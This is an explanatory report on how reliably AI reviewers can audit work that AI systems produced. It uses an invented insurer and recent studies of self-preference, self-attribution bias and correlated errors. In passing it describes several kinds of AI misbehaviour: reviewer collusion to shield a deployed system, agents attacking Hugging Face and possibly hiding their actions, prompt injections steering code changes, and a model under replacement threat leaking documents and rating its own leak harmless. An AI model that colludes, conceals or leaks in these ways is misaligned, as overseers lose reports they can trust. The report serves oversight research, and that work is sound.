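# When AI Systems Help Evaluate Outcomes Their Own Deployment Shaped

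## What does it mean for an AI to review work that AI helped produce?

AI review of AI work means using an AI system to audit, investigate or score a process in which an AI system has already taken part. The two may be the same system, closely related systems, or unrelated products. Both are usually language models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text to write text in response to their input, and that developers train further to follow instructions. Auditing has long used separation of duties to keep people from checking their own work. This means dividing a process so that no single party can both commit an error or fraud and hide it. It is harder to say who counts as a separate party with AI, because two systems assigned different roles can be copies of one program.

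A hypothetical home insurer receives 10,000 claims a year. An AI reads each claim and marks it for payment, investigation or refusal, and the staff mostly follow its recommendations. A year later, the directors want to know whether the claims were sorted well. Nobody has time to reread every file, so they give much of the review to an AI too.

The AI that sorted the claims is the deployed system. The AI that helps judge the sorting is the reviewer, and a person doing the same work is a human reviewer. The review relies on the records, which are the claim forms, photographs, letters, and notes that the deployed system wrote as it worked. The outcomes are what happened to people and money, such as who got paid, how quickly, and how much fraud went undetected. The deployed system affected both the records and the outcomes, because it wrote some of the notes and its sorting led to some of the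 results. For example, a customer with a sound claim may give up after a refusal, and the file then closes without a complaint.

Real insurers are close to this. In German pet insurance, Allianz processed 49.7% of claims fully automatically in 2025, according to its *For People. For Pets. For Trust*. In Australia, it has used a group of seven AI programs since July 2025 to handle small claims for food that spoils in power cuts. According to Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue*, separate programs check the customer's cover, the weather, signs of fraud and the amount due. An "audit agent" then reviews the process and writes a summary, which a member of staff uses to decide whether to pay. Allianz also runs dashboards that compare the AI outputs with actual claim outcomes. That is a sensible check, but when a person decides a payout from an AI's summary, the outcome is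 partly the AI's work.

### Agents and transcripts

Allianz's programs are agents. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "agent" for a system that pursues a goal autonomously, using tools such as a web browser, working in a loop and determining how to get the task done. A chatbot mostly responds to its user. The invented insurer's agent might open a policy, look up the weather on the date of a storm, ask the customer for a receipt and then draft a letter, without anyone directing each step.

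The stored record of such a run is its transcript, which holds the agent's instructions, its actions, the results that came back and any reasoning it wrote down. The text that a model writes while working towards an answer is called its visible reasoning, or chain of thought. Transcripts matter to a reviewer because, as the survey *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) points out, they hold intermediate decisions and tool use that the final output often does not show. For example, a transcript shows whether the agent ever opened the customer's photographs, which a reviewer could not tell from the refusal letter. But the deployed system also produced the visible reasoning, so a reviewer who relies on it is relying on the system's own account of the work under review.

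### Audit, incident review and performance assessment

If the insurer's directors ask "Did the sorting go well?", they could want an audit, an evaluation or an investigation. The US Government Accountability Office's *Program Evaluation* (2021) describes the agency as doing all three, calling it the "audit, evaluation, and investigative arm of Congress".

An audit checks whether a process meets a standard. Under the International Organization for Standardization's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), the auditor gathers objective evidence and compares it with a set of requirements, called the audit criteria, to determine how far the process fulfils them. The insurer's criteria might be that every refusal cites a clause of the policy and that a named person approves it. A reviewer can check both points file by file. The sorting could pass the audit and still be bad for customers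 if the approvals are hasty or the clauses are harsh. Independence also affects what the review should be called. *Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026) suggests that "evaluation" or "assurance" exercise may be a better term when a product team examines its own product.

Incident review starts from something that went wrong and asks what happened and why. If the deployed system refused sixty burst-pipe claims from one town in a single weekend, the directors would need a sequence of events and a cause, and a rate or a pass mark would be of little use. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines how OpenAI's agents, during a cybersecurity test, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. It covers which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order,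 how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself contributed. It does not cover how the behaviour arose in training or how effective OpenAI's safeguards were. Answering even these narrower questions requires a lot of access. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR, the research nonprofit where two of the three investigators work, wants such reviewers to have complete transcripts, interviews with staff and the ability to rerun the models in similar situations.

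A performance assessment asks how much good the deployment did. GAO calls this impact evaluation, which estimates what would have happened without the programme. If the insurer settled claims three days faster than the year before, the AI may be the reason, or a mild winter may have led to fewer claims. The insurer has no record of the same year without the AI, and the best substitute is a holdout, a randomly chosen set of claims that staff handle without it. The insurer has to set those claims aside at the start. The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions*, updated in July 2025, advises officials to consider evaluation as early as possible when they design an AI project. The UK Civil Service's *Major shift in government evaluation as Magenta Book is updated* (2026) lists the responsible use of AI in evaluation among the additions to the government's central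 evaluation manual.

### How close the reviewer stands to the deployed system

Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, separate two questions: whether a model can tell good behaviour from bad at all, and whether it can do so faithfully when the behaviour comes from a model made by the same company. The answer to the second may depend on how closely related the two models are.

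1. **The same conversation.** The agent has just sorted a claim, and staff ask it whether it sorted the claim correctly. Its own work is part of the text it is continuing.
2. **The same model in a fresh conversation.** The program is identical, but it starts with an empty history and receives the claim as a document to assess.
3. **The same model family.** The reviewer is a newer, larger or smaller version from the same developer.
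4. **Another developer's model.** The insurer buys its reviewer from a competitor of the company that supplied the sorter.
5. **A person who reads only AI summaries.** A claims manager signs off the review without opening the files.

Starting a new conversation can change how a model judges the same work, even though the model itself is unchanged. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Self-Attribution Bias* by presenting the same action either in the model's own earlier turn or in a new conversation as material from the user. Models tended to judge the action more favorably when it appeared in their own turn. Telling a model that it had written the material did not have that effect by itself.

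Models' preference for answers from their own family is weaker but measurable. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had four families of openly available models judge one another's answers. Judges from the answer's own family gave it 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support than other judges gave the same answer, although no judge scored text it had written itself.

An AI reviewer bought from another developer may still be related to the model that helped produce the work. *Preference Leakage* (2025) treats two models as related if they are the same model, if they belong to the same family, or if one inherits from the other. Inheritance occurs when a developer builds one model by further training another, or by training it on the other's outputs. The insurer's purchasing department would have trouble identifying inheritance from a brand name.

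The claims manager at the end of the list is the hardest to place. The manager is human and shares no training with the deployed system, but can judge only what the summary contains, so the manager's review is only as independent of that system as the model that wrote the summary. Wijk and colleagues faced the same problem in their own investigation. The AI agents they used for analysis produced well over a thousand pages, and the three investigators checked what they could and deferred to the agents for much of the rest.

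### Four ways the review can fail

- **Leniency:** the reviewer scores work more kindly because the work is its own, or resembles its own.
- **Shared error:** the reviewer passes a mistake because it would have made the same one, as when both models misread the same flood exclusion.
- **Altered evidence:** the deployment has changed the outcomes or the records, so that even a perfect reading of the file gives the wrong answer.
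- **Deliberate protection:** the reviewer recognises a problem and knowingly misreports it to shield the deployed system, which researchers call collusion.

A more distant reviewer should reduce leniency, and it may reduce shared error if the two models make different mistakes. It does not help with altered evidence, because an unrelated model reads the same incomplete file. Leniency and deliberate protection can look identical from outside. Khullar and colleagues think the bias they measured is unlikely to have the same cause as collusion, but they note that either one leads a monitor to rate an action too favourably.

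### What the error rates mean

Suppose the deployed system wrongly marked 200 of the 10,000 claims for refusal and sorted the other 9,800 correctly. The prevalence of the problem, meaning its share of all cases, is then 2%. Suppose also that the reviewer flags 80% of real problems (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 5% of sound cases (its false alarm rate). These rates are about what Hall and Thompson found for the strongest AI reviewers on one type of misbehaviour.

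| | Reviewer flags | Reviewer passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly marked for refusal | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Sorted properly | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 650 | 9,350 | 10,000 |

Only about one in four of the 650 flags is a real problem, even though the reviewer is right about 95% of the sound cases, because sound cases are so much more common. The reviewer also misses forty customers with good claims. If the insurer tunes it to find them, false alarms will rise, which is the trade-off Hall and Thompson emphasise.

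The same reviewer is much better at estimating how common the problem is. If *f* is the share of claims flagged, *s* the sensitivity and *a* the false alarm rate, the prevalence is (*f* − *a*) / (*s* − *a*). Here that is (0.065 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or 2%, which is the true prevalence. Hall and Thompson likewise conclude that AI auditors appear extremely useful for estimating average prevalence but do not yet look feasible where an organisation must catch nearly every case.

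The correction works only if *s* and *a* are right for the cases at hand, and leniency can make them wrong. Say the insurer measured 80% sensitivity on claims that people had sorted, but the reviewer catches only 60% of the errors when the deployed system is a close relative. It now flags 610 claims. The formula, still using 80%, puts the prevalence at about 1.5%, so the directors' report understates the problem by a quarter, and no one could tell this from the flags alone. Dubois and colleagues advise checking an AI reviewer against human labels, and sampling both cases it flagged and cases it didn't. For the insurer, that sample has to come from claims that the deployed system sorted.

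### Why organisations accept the risk

AI is used to review AI-assisted work mainly because agents produce more records than people can read. The Hugging Face investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, which Semafor put at roughly 10,000 novels' worth of text, and they judged that a similar investigation would have been completely infeasible without AI in the six days they had. Routine monitoring involves even larger numbers. IT Brief Australia reported that an OpenAI system monitoring the company's internal coding agents covered tens of millions of runs in five months and raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts. Internal auditors are interested in AI for similar reasons. In a podcast from the IIA, their professional institute, practitioners introduced "swarm auditing", in which AI agents work through audit tasks in parallel alongside human judgement.

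People could read a sample instead, and for some purposes they should. A human reviewer at the insurer who reads 200 claims at random will find about four of the wrongly marked ones. That is enough for a rough estimate of how common the error is, somewhere between 0.5% and 5%. But about 196 other customers will still have refusals they should not have had, and to find them, a person or an AI system has to go through the remaining 9,800 files.

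## Do AI reviewers go easier on their own work?

AI reviewers often go easier on their own work, though by less than the first studies suggested, and the size of the effect depends on how the work reaches the reviewer. Researchers have measured two effects. Self-preference is a reviewer's tendency to score its own outputs above others of equal quality, so testing for it requires work by at least two authors. Self-attribution bias is a reviewer's tendency to judge the same action more kindly when the conversation presents it as the reviewer's own. Testing for it requires only one piece of work, shown in two different places. The difference matters to an organisation because moving the review to a new conversation largely removes self-attribution bias but does little about self-preference.

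### A high win rate proves nothing by itself

Suppose the home insurer has two models each draft a refusal letter for the same 100 claims. One of the models then reviews each pair and picks its own letter as the better one 78 times. This could be favouritism, or the reviewer may have written better letters. If experienced staff read the same pairs and prefer the reviewer's letter in 70 of them, only the difference of 8 still needs explaining.

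Research on the subject grew quickly in 2024. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had models compare news summaries. They found that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, could recognise its own text, and linked this ability to self-preference. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, traced self-preference to what Khullar and colleagues summarise as familiarity. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to a given model, so text that resembles what the model would have written has low perplexity. Models gave higher scores to low-perplexity text, which nearly always includes their own output. On this account, a reviewer can favour its own work without recognising who wrote it.

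Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, point out that early tests did not compare a model's votes for itself with how often it deserved to win. They define the bias as the gap between those two rates, and split it into two parts:

bias = (1 − *w*) × *u* − *w* × (1 − *r*)

Here *w* is the share of pairs in which the reviewer's own answer is better. The reviewer picks its own answer at rate *u* when that answer is worse and at rate *r* when it is better. Suppose the insurer's reviewer wrote the better letter in 70 of 100 pairs, and picked its own letter in 66 of those 70 and in 12 of the other 30. Then *w* is 0.70, *u* is 0.40, *r* is about 0.94, and the bias is 0.12 − 0.04, or 0.08. The 0.12 comes from the 12 worse letters of its own that it picked, and the 0.04 from the 4 better ones it rejected. Because these errors partly cancel, the net excess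 of 8 wins understates how many worse letters the reviewer picked.

Even the 12 undeserved wins do not establish self-preference. The 30 claims on which the reviewer wrote the worse letter are probably harder than the rest, and it may have misunderstood some of them. A reviewer that misunderstands a claim will choose badly between any two letters about it, whoever wrote them.

### What remains when another model's bad answer takes its place

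Roytburg and colleagues built a control for this. They took the questions on which a reviewer had given a worse answer than its rival, and replaced the reviewer's answer with one from a different model that had also lost to the rival. This kept the questions just as hard but removed the reviewer's own writing from the pair. Self-preference is then how much more the reviewer supports its own bad answer than the other model's.

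For the insurer, this means revisiting the 30 claims and swapping in a third model's inferior letters. If the reviewer wrongly picks 10 of those letters, then 10 of its original 12 mistakes look like ordinary bad judgement, and only 2 are related to authorship.

Researchers reran four earlier studies with 16 models and nine datasets, covering 37,448 pairs of answers. Poor judgement on hard questions accounted for an average of 89.6% of the self-preference that the original methods measured. After correcting for this, about half of the experiments no longer showed statistically significant self-preference. The 2024 news-summary experiment held up worst. GPT-4 had voted for its own inferior summary about half the time, but it voted for other models' inferior summaries more often, by 18 percentage points on one set of articles and 23 on the other. Those sets held only 59 and 104 usable cases,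 so this is weak evidence that GPT-4 was hard on itself, but it doesn't support the idea that GPT-4 favoured itself.

The 10.4% is an average, and much more of the bias remained in some models. On a set of mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B, a large open model from Alibaba, voted for its own wrong answers 54% of the time before the control and still showed a 20-point excess after it. For Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, 23 of 65 points remained on a general-knowledge test. More bias tended to remain in larger models, and the control also changed how the models ranked. On coding problems, Qwen2.5-72B went from one of the least biased to the most biased. An insurer that had chosen its reviewer using the older figures could easily have chosen the wrong model.

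The control is imperfect because two answers that both lose to a rival may not be equally bad. When the team used only substitutes that gave the same wrong answer as the reviewer, the results were consistent but noisier. The team also relied on other AI models to judge which answer was better in open-ended tasks such as translation. Most of the reviewers were small or already old in 2026, so their average may not apply to stronger ones.

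### Passing one's own failed tests

Most organisations give a reviewer a checklist, or rubric, and ask whether the work meets each item, rather than asking which of two pieces of work it prefers. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested whether this protects against self-preference. Twelve models wrote programs for 177 coding problems and then judged all twelve sets of programs against 5,685 tests. Running the code shows whether a program passes a test, so the correct verdicts were known. The researchers counted how often each reviewer said a program had passed a test that it had failed.

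| Reviewer | Its own failures that it passed | Unrelated models' failures that it passed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.2 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 19.9% | 3.3% | 6.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 28.8% | 13.0% | 2.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.0% | 22.3% | 1.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52.3% | 50.9% | 1.0 |
| Qwen3 235B | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.8 |

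GPT-5 caught 98% of unrelated models' failures but only 62% of its own. Its ratio of 20 is so large partly because it made so few mistakes about other models' code, and it was the most accurate of the twelve reviewers. Even when reviewing its own code, GPT-5 missed a smaller share of failures than Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, missed in unrelated models' code. The ratio is therefore a poor guide to choosing a reviewer. About a third of Qwen3 235B's verdicts were wrong, mostly because it rejected correct code, even though it looks excellent in the table.

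A strong model may pass more of its own failures only because they are subtle and hard for any reviewer to spot. To account for this, Pombal and colleagues compared GPT-5 with one other model at a time, using only tests that both had failed. The effect was smaller in these comparisons, but GPT-5 was still about 5 times as likely to pass its own failure as Claude Sonnet 4.5's, and about 12 times as likely to pass its own as Qwen3 235B's. The comparisons rest on 209 and 247 tests, and the margins of error are wide (3 to 13 times for the first).

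It is less clear whether this is favouritism. If GPT-5 misread a problem when it wrote a program, it may misread the problem again when it grades that program. This shared error would produce the same results as leniency. The two need different remedies, because hiding the author's name would not correct a misreading.

The researchers also tried to find out what sets the effect off, by sorting outputs on three properties.

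Length affected self-preference on two of three benchmarks. On the coding problems, reviewers showed no self-preference for the shortest quarter of their own programs, but they were about 5 times as likely to pass a failing program from the longest quarter as one by an unrelated model. Long programs are harder to check, so any bias can affect the verdict more.

Perplexity explained less of the self-preference than the 2024 work had suggested. If familiar wording were the only cause, a reviewer would not favor its own text over equally familiar text from others. Among the most familiar outputs, the ratio was still 1.48 for coding and 1.03 for medical advice, but it was 0.94 on a test of following simple instructions, such as writing without commas.

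Leniency differed most by whether reviewers recognised their own work, which the researchers tested by asking each reviewer whether it had written a given output. On coding, the ratio was 1.88 for the reviewer's own programs that it recognised and 0.72 for those it did not, so reviewers were stricter with their own work when they took it for someone else's. This fits the 2024 finding about self-recognition, but it does not prove that recognition causes the leniency. A model could also be quicker to claim authorship of work it thinks is good, which would produce the same difference. The perplexity and recognition tests covered only the nine models with downloadable weights, so they do not explain GPT-5's result.

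The medical test was closer to real checklists, many of which include matters of taste. It used 5,000 health conversations and human-written criteria, and treated the majority verdict of five reviewers as the correct answer. GPT-5 gave itself a relative bonus of about 4.6 points out of 100, and Gemma 3 4B gave itself almost 11. The Llama and Claude models showed little self-preference or a bias against their own answers. Reviewers were especially generous to themselves on communication and on whether to refer someone for emergency care, and less so on whether an answer followed instructions. For the insurer, it is riskier to ask the letter's author "Was the letter considerate?" than "Does the letter cite a clause?", though the coding results show that self-preference can also affect answers to factual questions.

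On the instruction-following test, reviewers also favored their own outputs much more when asked to pick the better of two than when asked to check or score one at a time. An insurer can therefore reduce the problem a little by having a reviewer assess letters one at a time instead of comparing its own with a competing model's.

### Changing only the name

Some tests keep the work the same and change only the name on it. In *Structured but Fragile*, Malacaria and Zhang (2026) had versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok draft plans for defending computer networks within a budget. The same four models then rated the plans on a six-step scale, from very bad (1) to excellent (6). They rated the plans first without names and then with the names rotated, so that ChatGPT's plan carried Claude's name, Claude's plan carried Gemini's, and so on. Each model therefore rated one plan that carried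 its own name but that another model had written.

Across 108 comparisons, putting a reviewer's name on a plan did not change the average rating the reviewer gave it. ChatGPT raised its rating by 0.33 points and Claude by 0.11, while Gemini and Grok lowered theirs by 0.26 and 0.19. Malacaria and Zhang suggest that self-preference may not exist in this group of reviewers, but the experiment does not support a conclusion that broad. The plan under a reviewer's name was never the reviewer's own work, so the test measures the effect of the name and not of anything a model might recognise in its own output. The plans were also bare lists of security measures, with very little style to recognise. When the plans had no names, Gemini and Grok scored their own slightly higher than the other models' plans.

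Anthropic's April 2026 system card, or safety report, for Claude Mythos Preview included a self-preference test, which checks whether a Claude model rates a transcript more favourably when told that Claude wrote it. *Section 4b*, an online summary of part of the card, reports that the bias was under 0.2 points on a 10-point scale for Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 showed measurable favouritism, and Sonnet 4.6 fell in between. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, also has a section on "self-recognition bias". That card includes a review by Claude of Anthropic's alignment assessment, so the company has a direct interest in whether Claude can judge Claude fairly.

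In Anthropic's figures, its stronger models appear less biased, but Roytburg and colleagues found more bias left over in larger models, and GPT-5 had the highest ratio on the coding tests. These results may be compatible, because Anthropic told the reviewer who the author was, while the other two teams gave reviewers their own text and did not rely on a name. A strong model may well have learned to disregard a name but still find its own mistakes convincing.

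Other labels sway reviewers far more than a model's name does. When Malacaria and Zhang labelled a deliberately poor plan "optimal defender", its average rating rose by 1.68 points, from 1.76 to 3.44. Labelling the best plan a "poor strategy" lowered its rating by 0.44 points. The mislabelled poor plan beat the best plan 26% of the time when the instructions told reviewers to judge how far a plan reduced risk, but 71% of the time with looser instructions and free numerical scores.

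This matters for anyone who reviews transcripts. A deployed system's notes contain many verdicts on its own work, such as "claim correctly refused" or "all checks complete". These verdicts have the same form as the word "optimal" and appear in the record the reviewer reads, but nobody has shown that they sway a reviewer as much as that word did.

### When the work sits in the reviewer's own turn

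A chat model receives a conversation as a series of turns, some marked as the user's and some as its own. If an agent writes code and the user then asks "Is this code correct?", the code is in one of the agent's own turns. Khullar and colleagues tested how this affects the answer in ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They used the two formats described earlier, which place the work in a new conversation or in the model's own earlier turn, and a third in which the model writes the work and rates it in a single reply.

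In the main coding test, models wrote patches (proposed changes to a program) to fix real software problems, then rated each patch for correctness. The researchers picked problems that a weaker model had failed to solve, so there would be plenty of mistakes to find. They ran the software's own tests to see which patches worked.

The researchers report the results as AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". AUROC is the chance that the reviewer gives a randomly chosen working patch a higher score than a randomly chosen patch that doesn't work, with a tie counting as half. A reviewer that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. The curve shows how the reviewer performs at every possible cut-off score for accepting a patch. A higher cut-off catches more bad patches but also rejects more good ones, and the curve plots the share of bad patches caught against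 the share of good patches rejected.

When the reviewer rated patches in a new conversation, its AUROC was 0.99, meaning it put about 1 pair in 100 in the wrong order. The AUROC fell to 0.92 (about 8 pairs in 100) when the patch was in the reviewer's previous turn, and to 0.89 (about 11 in 100) when the reviewer wrote and rated the patch in the same turn. The same model wrote all the patches, so the drop reflects the format rather than the difficulty of the work.

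AUROC fell because the reviewers raised their scores for broken patches more than for working ones. Changing the cut-off can't fully correct this, because the scores of working and broken patches now overlap. If the reviewers had added two points to every patch's score, the ranking and the AUROC would have stayed the same, and an organisation could have corrected for the leniency by raising its cut-off by two points.

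In a second coding test, the researchers planted comments in the code that posed as notes from its maintainers and steered the model towards unsafe changes. Instructions hidden in material that an AI reads are called prompt injections. The team kept only the patches in which the model had followed the hidden instruction, so every patch had a security flaw and a careful reviewer should have approved none. In one setting, self-attribution made approval five times as likely.

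Individual ratings sometimes swung much further. In a simulated office, an AI assistant under threat of replacement could forward confidential documents to outsiders. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of such a leak 9 or 10 out of 10 when it read about the leak in a new conversation, but 0 when the leak was presented as its own action. Reversals in the other direction were 5 to 10 times rarer. Not every model showed the bias on every task, and an organisation could not have predicted from the model's name alone where it would appear.

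### Naming the author and thinking for longer

Khullar and colleagues compare the effect to commitment bias in people, who may stick with a failing plan because they started it. The comparison is loose, but models did show something similar in one experiment with multiple-choice tests, where they raised their rating of an answer after choosing it.

Naming the author had little effect. When the researchers kept the flawed patches in the user's turn and changed only the stated author, a given model's average scores usually stayed within half a point of each other on a 10-point scale. This is a reason to be careful with the near-zero results from Anthropic and from the cybersecurity plans, because both tests changed what the reviewer was told about the author, which is the weaker way to trigger leniency.

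The position of the text only partly explains the bias. The bias was much stronger when the patch in the reviewer's turn really was the reviewer's own, and it often disappeared when the researchers placed another model's patch there as though the reviewer had written it. Models must therefore be responding to something in their own text, though nobody has yet found the mechanism. But in 200 scenarios about scam emails, pop-ups and similar hazards, none of which the reviewers had produced, models still rated some actions as less risky when the actions appeared as their own.

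More reasoning may make an AI reviewer more accurate, but it does not reliably reduce either effect. Khullar and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 different amounts of hidden reasoning before it rated risky code, and the bias did not change consistently. On the instruction-following test, Pombal and colleagues found self-preference ratios for GPT-5 of 1.71 at low reasoning effort, 1.48 at medium and 1.60 at high, which are too close to tell apart. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 84% of verdicts right at its default setting and 92% at high effort, but its ratio rose from 0.98 to 1.63. Roytburg and colleagues asked their reviewers to reason step by step and got mixed results, with more self-preference in some Qwen models.

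### Why tests on stored examples flatter the reviewer

Developers usually test a reviewer on a fixed set of examples with known answers. The set is easy to reuse, and its results can be compared from month to month. But the examples come from people or other models, and self-attribution bias is weakest on such work.

In the coding test, a reviewer scored 0.99 when rating another model's patches, even in the two formats that place the patch in the reviewer's own turn. When it rated its own patches in those formats, it scored 0.92 and 0.89. A developer who tested the reviewer only on the other model's stored patches would conclude that the format was harmless and deploy the reviewer, which would then make roughly ten times as many ordering mistakes on its own patches as the test had indicated.

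Self-review also makes the cut-off less reliable. Suppose a software team accepts any patch that the reviewer rates 7 or higher, because almost no broken patch in the stored set scored that well. Once an agent starts to review its own patches, some of its broken ones score 7 or higher, and the team merges them. The team would not see the problem in its figures, because the reviewer still passed its test. This is one way the insurer's reviewer could show 80% sensitivity on claims that people had sorted and far less on claims it had sorted itself.

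A direct test is to have the AI review work it has just produced, in the format it will use in practice. This takes more effort because someone has to establish the right answer for each new piece of work.

### What a new conversation and hidden authorship repair

The simplest remedy for self-attribution bias is to present the work and its transcript in a new conversation as material to assess. The coding test supports this, since the same model, judging the same patches of its own, went from 0.89 or 0.92 back to 0.99. Khullar and colleagues call the failures they found relatively easy to avoid in this way. Developers have a financial reason not to do so, because a follow-up question in the existing conversation lets the system reuse text it has already processed, while in a new conversation it has to process the whole transcript again.

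It is less certain how well the remedy works for agents that run for hours, because the experiments used short tasks, often a single action. Long-running agents also condense their earlier work into summaries, and the researchers did not test whether the bias changes when a reviewer reads such a summary.

Starting a new conversation does not remove self-preference. Pombal and colleagues gave their reviewers the work as a document to check, and GPT-5 still passed 38% of its own failed tests. Hiding the author's name is worth doing because it takes almost no effort, but the results on names suggest that the gain will be small. Disguising the author's style would blind the reviewer more thoroughly, but it would be dangerous in an audit because rewriting a refusal letter could remove the phrase that makes the letter wrong.

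The insurer would probably gain more from withholding the deployed system's verdict until the reviewer has decided. It could give the reviewer the claim form, the photographs and the policy, record the reviewer's decision, and only then show the reviewer the original decision and notes. The reviewer would still see all the evidence, but could not rely on a line saying that the refusal was correct. The instructions should name the exact standard, for example whether the policy covers this damage, because the misleading label did much less harm when reviewers had a clear criterion.

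None of these steps gives the reviewer knowledge it lacked the first time. A model that misread the flood exclusion may well misread it again in a new conversation, even with the names and notes removed.

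## How much does it help to use a different model as the reviewer?

Adding a different model usually catches more problems than running the same model twice, but fewer than two independent reviewers would. Errors are correlated even between models from competing companies, meaning that the models are wrong on the same cases more often than they would be by chance.

### Why competing models make the same mistakes

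Developers train their models on much of the same public text, so a mistake that appears on thousands of websites can end up in several models. They also use similar methods and train some models on other models' outputs. Anthropic, for example, trained Claude Opus 4.8 partly on "synthetic data generated by other models".

The instructions can also mislead every reviewer in the same way. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised decision models from two vendors and found that the two kinds of judge made correlated errors. Possible reasons include shared training, overly literal reading and unwritten scoring conventions. If the insurer's staff follow an unwritten rule about burst pipes, no AI reviewer will take it into account, whoever built the reviewer.

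### The chance that both reviewers miss a problem

Suppose two reviewers each miss a share *p* of the problems. The chance that both miss the same problem is

*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

Here *ρ* (rho) is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if the misses are independent, and 1 if both reviewers miss exactly the same problems. If each reviewer misses 20% of the problems, two independent reviewers both miss 4%. With *ρ* = 0.5, they both miss 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16, or 12%.

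The insurer's first reviewer missed 40 of the 200 wrongly refused claims. An independent second reviewer with the same miss rate would leave 8 of them undetected, but one whose misses correlated with the first's at *ρ* = 0.5 would leave 24. Staff have to check every claim that either reviewer flags, so a second reviewer also adds false alarms.

The formula also applies to the deployed system and its reviewer. Dividing it by *p* gives *p* + *ρ*(1 − *p*), the chance that the reviewer gets a case wrong when the deployed system already has. Suppose the reviewer sorts all 10,000 claims from scratch and, like the deployed system, gets 2% wrong. If their errors were independent, the reviewer would repeat about 4 of the deployed system's 200 mistakes. At *ρ* = 0.39, the average across nine models in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), it would repeat about 80. It would then catch only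 about 60% of the deployed system's errors, despite being right about 98% of all claims. The correlation for insurance claims could be quite different, since Kohli's models made errors much more often.

### How similar the mistakes are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers on two large sets of multiple-choice questions. On one set, with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. On the other, with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, against 13% by chance. These figures leave out questions that only one model got wrong, so they are not values of *ρ*. They still matter for review, because a reviewer that would have given the same wrong answer is likely to approve it.

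Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, by about 2 percentage points on the first set and 7 on the second. More accurate models also agreed more, even when they came from different companies. Models sold under different brands can be very similar. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

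Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of similarity called CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement). It corrects for the fact that two accurate models will agree often simply because both are right:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

For example, two models that each get 90% of yes-or-no questions right would agree on 82% of them if their errors were independent. If they actually agree on 91%, CAPA is 0.09 / 0.18, or 0.5. In this simple case, CAPA equals *ρ*. For questions with more options, CAPA counts two different wrong answers as disagreement and accounts for the probability each model gave each option.

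One study used 8,707 questions to test whether AI judges favour models that resemble them. The researchers measured similarity from multiple-choice answers, then had nine judges mark 39 models' free-text answers without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to more similar models, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of the higher marks were deserved, because better models also tend to be more similar to a good judge. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct but only 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had done better on the multiple-choice version of the questions.

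Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when different developers had built them. This is worrying for organisations that plan to use stronger models to check each other. However, the evidence comes from multiple-choice questions and does not establish what causes the similarity.

### Results from 2026

Kohli's experiment is more useful for estimating *ρ*, because it measured the correlation between reviewers' errors directly. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer for each of the 1,000 items was the majority view of 100 people. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.16 to 0.60, depending on the pair. Pairs from the same family averaged only 0.047 higher than other pairs, and the three most correlated pairs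 were all from different companies.

The nine models together gave about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. To calculate this, Kohli divided the number of reviewers, *k*, by 1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*, where *ρ* is the average correlation between reviewers. The panel was 72.0% accurate by majority vote, compared with 71.8% for its best member. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Some items were ambiguous to people too, but the problem remained on items where at least 80% of people agreed. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46.

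Newer models also miss many of the same software bugs. *PROBE* (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna nine times and compared its findings with bugs that human maintainers had identified. Another model found only 5% of the bugs that Luna missed in all nine runs, but 87% of those Luna found every time. If the other models' finds had been spread at random within each type of bug, both figures would have been 12–17%. Some bugs are probably hard for any model, but an organisation still gains little from a second reviewer on the bugs the first one misses.

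### Preference for relatives

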